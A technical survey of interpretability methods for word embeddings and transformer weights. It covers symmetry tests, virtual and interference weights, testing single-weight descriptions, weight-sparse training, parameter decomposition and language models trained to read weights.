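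A model learns patterns in order of their strength under a particular loss, which can differ from their importance to a reader. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) shows in a simplified model that ordinary training learns to distinguish common classes before rare ones, while giving rare classes more weight in the loss makes it learn both at the same time. A feature missing from an embedding may still be present in the corpus, but too weak to be learned with the given number of dimensions or length of training.

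### A procedure for reading an embedding

Interpreting a set of embeddings starts with listing the transformations that leave the model's predictions unchanged, then crossing off those that training ruled out. For plain word2vec, the list includes every rotation and every stretch that the context vectors can undo. A separate penalty on each set of vectors, or a fixed length for all of them, generally leaves only rotations. If small starting weights are the only reason to rule out a stretch, anyone making a claim that depends on a fixed scale should mention those weights.

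Next, apply the remaining transformations to the claim.

| Claim | Still true after a rotation? | Still true after a stretch? |
|---|---|---|
| The third coordinate of "bank" is large | No | No |
| The cosine of two word vectors is 0.8 | Yes | No |
| The product of "bank" and the context "river" is 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| "River" favours "bank" over "office" by 1.39 | Yes | Yes |
| "King" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman" | Yes | Yes |
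| The months lie on a closed loop in calendar order | Yes | Yes |
| The nearest month to March is February or April | Yes | No |

The last claim is false, because rescaling a coordinate can change which vectors are nearest to each other. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), multiplying the first coordinate by 10 moves March to (5, 0.87) and November to (5, −0.87), which makes November the nearest month to March. The circle becomes a long ellipse, but the months keep their order around it.

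One can run this test on a real embedding by multiplying the word vectors by a random invertible matrix and repeating the analysis. If a list of nearest neighbours changes, it depends on a scale that the word-context products don't determine, and whoever publishes the list should say what set that scale. A claim that passes the test can still be wrong, because the product for a rare pair may estimate its PMI poorly, so it's also worth checking the claim against the original counts.

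## Reading transformer weights: what is fixed and what the input changes

Unlike word2vec, a transformer changes each token's vector according to the surrounding text. The weights that do this are fixed once training ends, but their effects depend on the input. The same weight can multiply a token's odds by six in one sentence and barely change them in another.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of additions to a residual stream, the vector the model keeps for each position in the text. The stream starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer then adds to it twice, once through attention and once through hidden units.

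An attention head, which brings information from earlier positions to the current one, uses its query and key matrices to give each token so far a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores s into attention values that add up to 1:

Aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

The head's value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, the head adds this to the current position:

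A₁ W_O W_V x₁ + A₂ W_O W_V x₂ + …

So attention determines which tokens the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

A hidden unit works at a single position. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and stays off if the sum is below a threshold. Otherwise it multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7.

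### Attention and thresholds

Suppose a head copies names. If it gave all its attention to an earlier "Ralph", it would add 2.0 to the logit for "Ralph" as the next token. This 2.0 is fixed because it is a product of weights. If the head's attention to "Ralph" is 0.9, it adds 1.8 to the logit and multiplies the odds of "Ralph" by about 6. If its attention is 0.1, it adds 0.2 and multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

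The attention to "Ralph" can change with the number of other tokens, even when its score stays the same. If its score is 2.2 higher than the score of the only other token, the attention is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, because e^2.2 is about 9. In a longer text with 81 other tokens at the lower score, it is 9/(9 + 81), or 0.1.

The 2.0 is therefore the change in the logit per unit of attention. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by imagining running a model twice, recording the attention values the first time and holding them fixed the second time. With those values fixed, the logits of a one-layer model without hidden units are a linear function of the tokens, so we can read the weights much like those of any other linear model.

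Thresholds are harder to deal with. Suppose a weight of 2 connects an input of 1 to a hidden unit, and the unit outputs the amount by which its sum exceeds 3. The weight's local effect depends on what the unit's other inputs supply:

| Other inputs supply | Output with the weight | Output without it | Local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The input and the weight are the same in all three rows. If the unit uses JumpReLU instead, it outputs its whole sum once the sum passes the threshold, and the local effects are 0, 4 and 2. A weight can therefore have an effect twice as large as its own value. A reader needs to know only the attention to interpret a copying weight, but needs to know what all the other inputs add up to when interpreting a weight into a hidden unit.

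A weight can also have the same local effect on two inputs but be useful for one and harmful for the other. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely. In a one-layer model, "in" and "at" affect only how much the head attends to "keep", and "keep" alone determines which next tokens the head favours. The head must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The weight from "keep" to "mind" might add 1.8 to the logit for "mind" after both prepositions, which helps the prediction after "in" and hurts it after "at".

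### Why this differs from ambiguity in words

The way local effects depend on context is easy to confuse with the way word meaning does. "Rock" can mean stone or a kind of music, and a transformer has to distinguish them. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, uses the way transformers do this to take a position in a debate in the philosophy of language. Semantic minimalists hold that a sentence has a literal meaning that stays the same across uses. Contextualists point to sentences like "The leaves are green", which can be true or false of brown leaves painted green, depending on the occasion. Radical contextualists add that a word's standing meaning, the part it brings to every use, is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says.

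Grindrod assumes that language models successfully interpret sentences, and acknowledges that this is controversial. On that assumption, a token's row in the embedding table is its standing meaning, because the model looks up the same row every time. Attention then modifies the vector in almost every case, as contextualists would expect. But the row and the modified vector have the same format, and the rows already seem to carry meaning. In the language model BERT, for example, the nearest neighbours of the row for "horse" include "horses", "dog" and "cattle". Grindrod therefore places transformers between minimalism and radical contextualism.

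The shared format is weak evidence, because Elhage and colleagues point out that later vectors often also hold information about other tokens. The neighbours are better evidence, and they also show that a row can mix several senses. The nearest neighbours of "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". A row of counts for "bank" mixes senses in the same way.

In Grindrod's account, an activation varies, such as the vector for "rock" in a particular sentence. In the examples with attention and thresholds, the size of a fixed weight's effect varies, and it would do so even in a language where every word had only one sense. Most of a transformer's weights don't belong to a word, and Grindrod leaves the hidden units out of the account. So even if an embedding row is a standing meaning, it doesn't follow that a weight in a value matrix has one.

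### Reading weights without running the model

Because the weights are fixed, one can try to read them without giving the model any text. But the numbers in the residual stream, like the coordinates of a word embedding, have no labels. The main methods therefore rely on products of weights, which stay the same if one rotates the stream and all the matrices that use it.

Vocabulary projection is one method for reading a weight vector. It takes the dot product of that vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a hidden unit writes the vector (2, 1), and the tokens "green", "lime" and "red" have the vectors (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The dot products are 3, 2 and −1, so the unit directly raises the scores of "green" and "lime" relative to "red". Sorting the whole vocabulary by dot product gives a readable list.

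Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this method to all of a transformer's weight matrices. For an attention head, the result is a table of token pairs. They examined some of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium and found heads whose strongest pairs were about word parts, gender or geography. For hidden units, they compared the top 100 tokens for a unit's input weights with the top 100 for its output weights. The two lists often covered the same topic, such as months or body organs, but these examples came from the roughly 5% of units whose lists shared at least 15 tokens.

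Chance would produce an average overlap of about 0.2 tokens, so the match in those units is real. The other 95% may still be readable, since a unit that responds to "Barack" and writes "Obama" would have no overlap. But because Dar and colleagues chose the heads by hand and selected the units by overlap, the examples don't show how many of the model's weights one can read this way.

A comparison of two BERT models trained from different random starting points is stronger evidence. After projection, each layer of one model tended to match the same layer of the other, while without projection the matches looked random. One would expect this if the projection removes each model's arbitrary coordinates and keeps something the two models share.

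Like Elhage and colleagues, Dar and colleagues ignore layer normalization, which rescales the stream, on the grounds that it changes only the size of a vector. That is reasonable for ranking tokens, but the rescaling depends on the input, so it is another reason a weight's local effect varies.

The other method multiplies the matrices between two components of a model. Elhage and colleagues call the results *virtual weights*, because they describe direct connections that the model doesn't store as separate numbers. If one unit writes a vector to the stream and a later unit reads from the stream with its own weight vector, the virtual weight between them is the dot product of those vectors. The simplest virtual weights connect a token's embedding directly to the unembedding. In a model with no layers, they would approximate the logarithm of the probability that one token follows another, which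 one could also get by counting. In a model with layers, they tend to cover what the other paths miss, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, combine the two methods. They replace a layer's hidden units with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate those units using a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The direct contribution of one feature to a later one is then

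activation of the earlier feature × virtual weight between the two

Only the activation depends on the input. To describe a feature, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the weights to find tokens whose connection to it is unusually strong compared with all the others. Then they run the model on each of these tokens and discard any that don't activate the feature. They added this step because many features depend on context, and the weights alone can be misleading for those features.

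### Superposition and interference weights

Virtual weights can also mislead because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. This is likely in large transformers because so many components share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions.

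In the smallest interesting case, three features must pass through two dimensions and come out unchanged. Three perpendicular directions don't fit into two dimensions, so the model does best by setting the features' directions 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, as intended, but the virtual weight to each of the other two is cos 120°, or −0.5.

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Units that replace negative sums with zero remove the two −0.5 errors. If the first two features are active, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. This is a good compromise when features rarely occur together. But the −0.5s are in the table whatever the input is, and someone who read it would conclude that the features are supposed to inhibit one another. Virtual weights like these, which exist because of superposition and are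 irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, are called interference weights.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) trained a larger version of this model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. Its table has 10,000 virtual weights, but the task requires only the 100 that connect each feature to itself. When they trained a second model from a different random starting point, the required weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. When they trained the models for longer, the required weights matched perfectly, but the interference weights still didn't.

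In that toy model, a reader could ignore the small weights. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder one, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random set of required connections. Its required and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. They found this setup after some searching, and the pattern didn't hold when they trained the model to convergence. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

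The note gives two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the model didn't need superposition. The second is based on how the loss changes when the weight is ablated. These definitions can disagree. Suppose a connection would ideally have a weight of 1, but the model leaves it at 0 to avoid causing errors elsewhere. Under the first definition, the connection has a real weight of 1 and interference of −1, which add up to 0. Under the second, there is no weight to ablate, so there is no interference. The second definition is easier to apply to a real language model, because nobody knows the ideal weights.

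### Interference in a one-layer language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied the second definition to a transformer trained on English text and code. The transformer has about 2.9 million weights. It has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 hidden units, a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

They replaced the hidden units with a 4,096-feature transcoder, then computed every virtual weight between inputs, features and logits. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 possible positions, 5,120 in all.

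| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, for the attention scores of four heads | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original model. These virtual weights can't vary independently because they are all products of a few much smaller matrices.

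For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", and the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The strongest single contribution from attention is to "ely", and from the hidden units to "ATION". The model gets the right answer because "E" is the only token that all the paths promote to some extent.

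Turner and colleagues use two measures to distinguish useful virtual weights from interference. The *effectiveness* of a weight is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It is an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, averaged over text. (This is the divergence that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim record separately for each position when they ablate a stored weight.) For a virtual weight w that leads to a logit,

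effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is the activation of the source, and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. If the source is a token, s is 1 whenever it is present. A weight of 3 to a target with a probability of 0.0001 then has an effectiveness of 0.00045 each time the source occurs. A weight of 1 to a target with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 200 times as much. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the other paths make its target very unlikely.

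The *helpfulness* of a weight is the average change in the loss when one removes it. If s is 1, removing the weight changes the loss by

ln[1 − p(1 − e^(−w))]

plus w whenever the target token really does come next. If the token with a probability of 0.3 comes next 30% of the time, removing the weight of 1 raises the loss by −0.21 + 0.30 = 0.09, so the weight is helpful. If the token comes next only 10% of the time and the model still gives it 0.3, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.11. The weight is then harmful, although it is exactly as effective as before. Because "utions" never follows "IN", the weight between them is harmful whenever it has any effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

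Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top and puts "T" first and "E" second. The largest weights can still be very helpful, as in a feature that responds to Chinese text, where they point to the first bytes of Chinese characters. A feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some interference remains, with harmful weights mixed in among the helpful ones.

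Attention and thresholds can make even the helpful weights hard to read. One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code, yet its weight from the newline token is only weakly positive. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these matter little because input through attention cancels most of their variation. The most useful weights are large negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Newlines and other whitespace tokens both get input through attention from code such as "public". The negative weights mean that other whitespace needs much more of this input to reach the threshold, so usually only newlines activate the feature.

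### How much of the table is interference

In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the most effective ones were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective weights hardly affected the loss. This makes sense, because training puts the most pressure on weights with large effects and little on weights that rarely affect the predictions.

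Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole table, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by 0.01 nats from a starting value of 3.38, which means the probability of the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, lowering that probability by about 7%. The loss rose much more when they chose which weights to remove by size.

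Fifteen percent of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of weights in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only about 1%, roughly as many as in the original, the predictions got much worse. In another random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though most of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights could preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but finding the right ones would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for this model. The estimate also adds up the effects of individual weights, and removing many weights together may change those effects.

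Olah and colleagues show how this can go wrong in one of their toy models. Two groups of features never occur together, and the features in each group tend to excite one another and inhibit the other group. Each weight may then contain a lot of noise and a little of this shared pattern. Removing one weight could reduce the loss by removing its noise, but removing all of them would destroy the pattern and increase the loss.

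Turner and colleagues suspect that no better way of scoring the weights would make the table much smaller, and that the problem is using tokens and features as its rows and columns. For example, the model might use broader categories, such as tokens that end words and tokens that begin them. A single connection between two categories would appear in the table as thousands of separate weights. This is plausible, but nobody has yet found categories that make the table small.

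### From one layer to larger models

The "utions" weight is good evidence that interference occurs in a trained language model. It connects one token to another, so it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. But it would be a mistake to apply the percentages to larger models. This model has no layer normalization, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices. In a model with normalization, the same connections depend on the input. This model was also still improving when training stopped, and a fully trained one might have a different share of interference.

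Both measures are averages over text like the training data, so a weight that is ineffective there could still matter for an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A researcher can reasonably ignore the "utions" weight when studying how a model normally works, but may not be able to when looking for ways to break it.

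Interference weights also can't be removed from the stored model one at a time. The embedding for "IN" has 256 numbers, and all of them contribute to the direct virtual weights from "IN" to the 4,096 possible next tokens. Changing any of these numbers to weaken the weight to "utions" would change the weights to other tokens too. Labeling a virtual weight helpful or harmful therefore doesn't label any particular number in the model.

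For larger models, researchers use measures that take less computation than helpfulness. One of them, TWERA, adjusts each virtual weight according to how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features with nearly identical vocabulary projections, both full of words for "green". Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. According to TWERA, the second feature was connected mostly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, which may explain why suppressing it didn't change the answer. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

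They then tested whether such connections help more generally. For 10 groups of three to five similar features, they asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which feature would change the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
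| Texts and vocabulary projection | 0.446 |
| Texts and TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the vocabulary projection. But even the best score is closer to random guessing than to a perfect ranking, and 10 groups is a small sample. TWERA also needs statistics from running the model on text, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone.

Another option is to explain how a model produces its output for one prompt, rather than look for a description that holds for every input. *Circuit Tracing* presents a method for doing this, which Anthropic's researchers developed partly to avoid interference weights. For a single prompt, the attention values are known and each feature is either on or off, so every connection has a definite local effect. With a different prompt, the same connection may have a different effect or none.

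## Testing whether a transformer weight has one meaning

Tracing a circuit explains what a connection does on one prompt. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead look for a single short description of a weight that holds across all of a model's usual text. The description only has to identify where in a text the weight matters, so they can test it by switching the weight on and off in those places.

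### Removing a weight and putting it back

They first run the model twice on the same text, once intact and once with the weight set to zero. At each position they compare the two predictions for the next token. They collect the positions that account for 90% of the total difference and show them to another language model, with up to eight tokens of context on each side. This second model writes a rule as a short Python function that returns true or false for any position. One rule returns true whenever the current token is "import" or "from". A single attempt is unreliable, so the second model writes 100 candidate rules for each weight, and they keep the one with the best score as the description.

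The score comes from four losses. Here is an invented example:

| Where the weight is active | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 3.000 |
| Nowhere | 3.010 |
| Only where the rule holds | 3.001 |
| Only where the rule fails | 3.008 |

Removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. *Recovery* is the share of this damage that disappears when the weight returns only where the rule holds, and *inverse* is the share that disappears when it returns only where the rule fails:

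recovery = 1 − (3.001 − 3.000) / 0.010 = 0.9

inverse = 1 − (3.008 − 3.000) / 0.010 = 0.2

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse) = 0.8

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75, so this one passes. Real effects are much smaller than in the example. Removing a single weight changes the loss by between less than 0.000001 and about 0.001.

If a weight affected only the prediction at the position where it was active, recovery and inverse would always add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.1, which is possible because attention can carry the effect to later positions. Since the sum is still close to 1, the two numbers largely measure the same thing. A rule that is always true gets a perfect score on both, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, even though it says nothing about when the weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule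 that holds at more than half of all positions. A rule that picks positions at random recovers about the same share of the effect as the share of positions it covers, so with this limit it can't be expected to score above 0.5.

The limit of one half is lenient. A rule that covers half the text and three quarters of the weight's effect would pass, even though the effect would be only 1.5 times as concentrated there as in the text as a whole.

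### Results for four models

The best of 100 rules can easily fit a particular text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut their text into 12 slices. They use the first slice to write and choose the rule, another for a single check on new text, and the remaining ten for a stricter test. A weight passes the stricter test only if its average score over the ten slices is at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. They call the share of weights that pass this test the "robust rate".

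Two of the four models are weight-sparse, meaning training forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained the first on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Drori trained the second on simple stories, together with the third, a dense model of the same architecture. The fourth is Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

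| Model | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the layers of hidden units. They exclude weights of zero because a weight that never matters is trivial to describe correctly.

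The two story models give the fairest comparison because they differ in sparsity but share the same architecture and data. The code model's higher rate may be partly due to the code itself, since short rules about tokens probably work better in code than in prose.

The paper's abstract also gives a range of 12 to 31% for the share of weights with a single short description. The paper doesn't derive this range, and no column in the table matches it. The closest figures are for weights with large effects, meaning those in the sparse models whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001. Roughly a quarter of these are robustly interpretable, and the introduction gives a share of up to 20 to 30%. The abstract probably refers to this group, in which case its range is compatible with the lower robust rates. The right figures for nonzero weights in general are still 15.0% and 9.6%.

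Effect size also complicates the comparison with dense models. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure. No weight in the Pythia-70m sample had an effect of 0.0001 or more. A low robust rate therefore shows that this method can't describe most dense weights one at a time, but it doesn't show that they have no describable role.

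When the researchers drew a new sample of text, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights remained in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. So in a sparse model, the score depends mostly on the weight rather than the sample of text. It also depends on the language model that writes the rules. Switching to another changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more good rules. The sparse models scored higher than the dense ones whichever language model wrote the rules.

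Some of the descriptions reveal more than a description of the whole unit would. One unit in the sparse story model is active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "said". Only the strongest 20 of its 86 nonzero input weights had effects large enough to analyse. Six of these respond to speech verbs and raise the unit's activation. Three respond to verbs like "thought" and "believed" and lower it, and others respond to "would", to commas and full stops, or to particular words. "Speech verbs", though a fair label for the unit, is therefore wrong for most of these weights. Some of the weaker rules also failed the test, including the one for "would" and "could", which had a recovery of only 0.27.

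### How the allowed rules affect the verdict

One weight in the code model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. The best rule scored −0.98 when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed only rules about the current token, and +0.83 when they also allowed rules about tokens up to eight positions back. The same weight would therefore count as uninterpretable under the first set of rules and interpretable under the second.

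This is because the same token can open or close a string, and you can tell which only from the preceding text. A recovery score can be as low as −0.98 because a weight may lower the loss in some places and raise it in others. In the invented example, that score would mean a loss of 3.0198 with the weight restored where the rule holds, which is higher than the loss of 3.010 without the weight.

A claim that a weight has no single meaning is therefore always relative to the language used to state meanings. Python rules about nearby tokens can't express that a phrase refers to a person, and they are poorly suited to tracking anything over a long passage. A weight that depends on such things fails the test even if a person could describe it in one sentence, so the robust rates are probably too low in this respect.

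A richer language would also allow more bad descriptions. With no restrictions, a rule could list every position where the weight matters and score close to 1 on the text it came from. Such a list would fail on new text, so the held-out slices matter more as the language gets richer. But all the slices came from the same kind of text, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the rule holds for other kinds.

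Even a perfect rule identifies only where a weight matters. Someone still has to look at how the predictions change in those places to learn that the weight in the example suppresses closing quotation marks.

### Training a model to have readable weights

In a dense transformer, there is little reason for a single weight to correspond to anything describable, because rotating the residual stream and the matrices that use it changes the weights but not the predictions. Suppose a unit reads one feature of the stream with the weights (2, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, the weights are (1.41, 1.41), and the unit uses both to read the feature. Limiting the number of nonzero weights favours the first version, which has one instead of two.

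Gao and colleagues impose such a limit during training. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks gradually, and in their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only about 1 in 4 activations.

To find out whether this helps, they wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible next tokens. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task low. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text.

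In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One hidden unit is positive after either kind of opening mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Studying this task alone would therefore leave the other 32 unexplained, which is a good reason to test weights on all kinds of text.

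Gao and colleagues check a circuit in two ways. They replace the activations outside it with their averages, after which the model should still be able to do the task, and they remove the circuit, after which it should fail. A better test is to predict a mistake the model will make. One of their models decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with only one bracket. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

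For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it easier to read but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both readability and predictions, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this kind of training to produce a frontier model.

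They also tried to interpret a dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a map to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they describe these results as preliminary.

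### Splitting a dense matrix into components

Another approach to dense models, parameter decomposition, replaces the stored weights with better units. It rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of components, each with a vector v for reading and a vector u for writing. A component takes the dot product of v with the input and adds that multiple of u to the output.

The same matrix can be written as many different sums of components. For example, the matrix that passes two inputs through unchanged can be built from two components that read and write (1, 0) and (0, 1), or from two that read and write (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The matrix alone gives no basis for preferring either pair, so a method for choosing between them must use some other criterion.

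In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published VPD, a method that chooses components by ablation. It learns which components matter at each position in a text. Training favours sets of components where only a few matter at a time and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the predictions much. They demonstrated it on a four-layer language model.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the model's activations to choose how to split a weight matrix into components. Its method, ASPD, learns sparse features from the residual stream, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one component, which is switched on exactly when the feature is active. The features must reproduce the activations, and the active components, about 32 per token on average, must reproduce the matrix's output.

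They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder, in which each feature also has a reading vector and a writing vector. They used each method to decompose one matrix in each of three language models, the largest with 8 billion weights. In the first test, a language model saw four texts on which a component was active and one text from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. In the second, they removed components from the real weight matrix to change one chosen feature of its output. They measured how much that feature changed relative to all the others, then divided the result by the same measurement for randomly chosen components.

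| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, ASPD (chance is 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Odd one out, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Odd one out, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Targeted edit, ASPD (chance is 1) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Targeted edit, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Targeted edit, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD beat VPD in every comparison, but Cao and colleagues ran the comparisons themselves and used VPD on models far larger than the one it was demonstrated on. ASPD's advantage over the transcoder is less consistent.

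The scores on these tests would also reveal a false reading. A component without a consistent theme would score 0.2 on the first test, and one with a theme but no matching effect would score about 1 on the second. A third test can detect components that are active on one topic but affect the output on another. Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, found the feature that each component affected most, and had a language model rate how similar the component and feature were in meaning. On a scale where random pairs score 0 and the maximum is about 2, ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2 small, but only 0.61 on Qwen-3-8B and 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B.

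The editing test is especially important because ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the original matrix. They only have to reproduce its output on typical text, so a component could imitate the matrix without being part of it. Subtracting components from the real weights checks this directly.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for a well-studied circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one pair of components from the weights strongly suppressed the attention pattern of a head that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Other components were too coarse. One was active on any token after a name, but the mechanism seems to need the token after "John" specifically.

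The decomposition also gives a reader more numbers to examine. Each attention matrix in GPT-2 small has about 590,000 weights (768 × 768), but its 6,144 components contain about 9.4 million numbers, 16 times as many.

### Describing features from their connections

Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep the transcoder's features and use virtual weights to suggest tokens that describe them. Some suggested tokens have a direct connection to the feature at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. Others come from the descriptions of earlier features with a strong connection to it. They then check whether each suggested token activates the feature. At least one token passed the check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

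A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the check is necessary. It is active on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On the prompt "The team completed all", the largest contribution to the feature came from the embedding of "all" (8.91). The second largest (8.03) came from a feature in layer 18 that does have strong direct connections to "all" and "All".

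The check can also reject a sensible connection. For example, one feature in layer 3 is active on Python code that draws plots, and it has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". The check discards these words because they don't activate the layer 3 feature by themselves. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature and appears in many of the texts where the feature is most active. The resulting description is true but leaves out the plotting code. As with the quotation marks, the problem is the language of the description, which here allows only single tokens without context.

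Running single tokens exposes false connections, but it doesn't show whether a description is incomplete. To test for that, Golimblevskaia and colleagues measure whether a feature is active mainly on text that fits its description or also on unrelated text. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature did better on this measure than descriptions based on weights, but the weight-based descriptions did as well or better at specifying text that would activate the feature.

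### Training a language model to read weights

All the methods so far involve running the model at some point. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, train a language model to answer questions about another network from its weights alone. They convert each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the language model takes as input like a token, along with a label for the matrix it came from. The networks it is asked about are transformers with about 2,000 weights, which sort four-token sequences into ten classes.

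Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt first tested whether the language model could use a network's weights at all, by training it to calculate the network's output. When it had to calculate a whole block of hidden units in one step, its accuracy stopped at 45%. Guessing would give about 10%, but a classifier that used only the block's input and ignored the weights of its hidden units got 45.1%, so the language model had apparently learned to ignore those weights too. When they had it do one matrix multiplication at a time and left the other steps to ordinary code, its accuracy on new networks rose to 99.0%.

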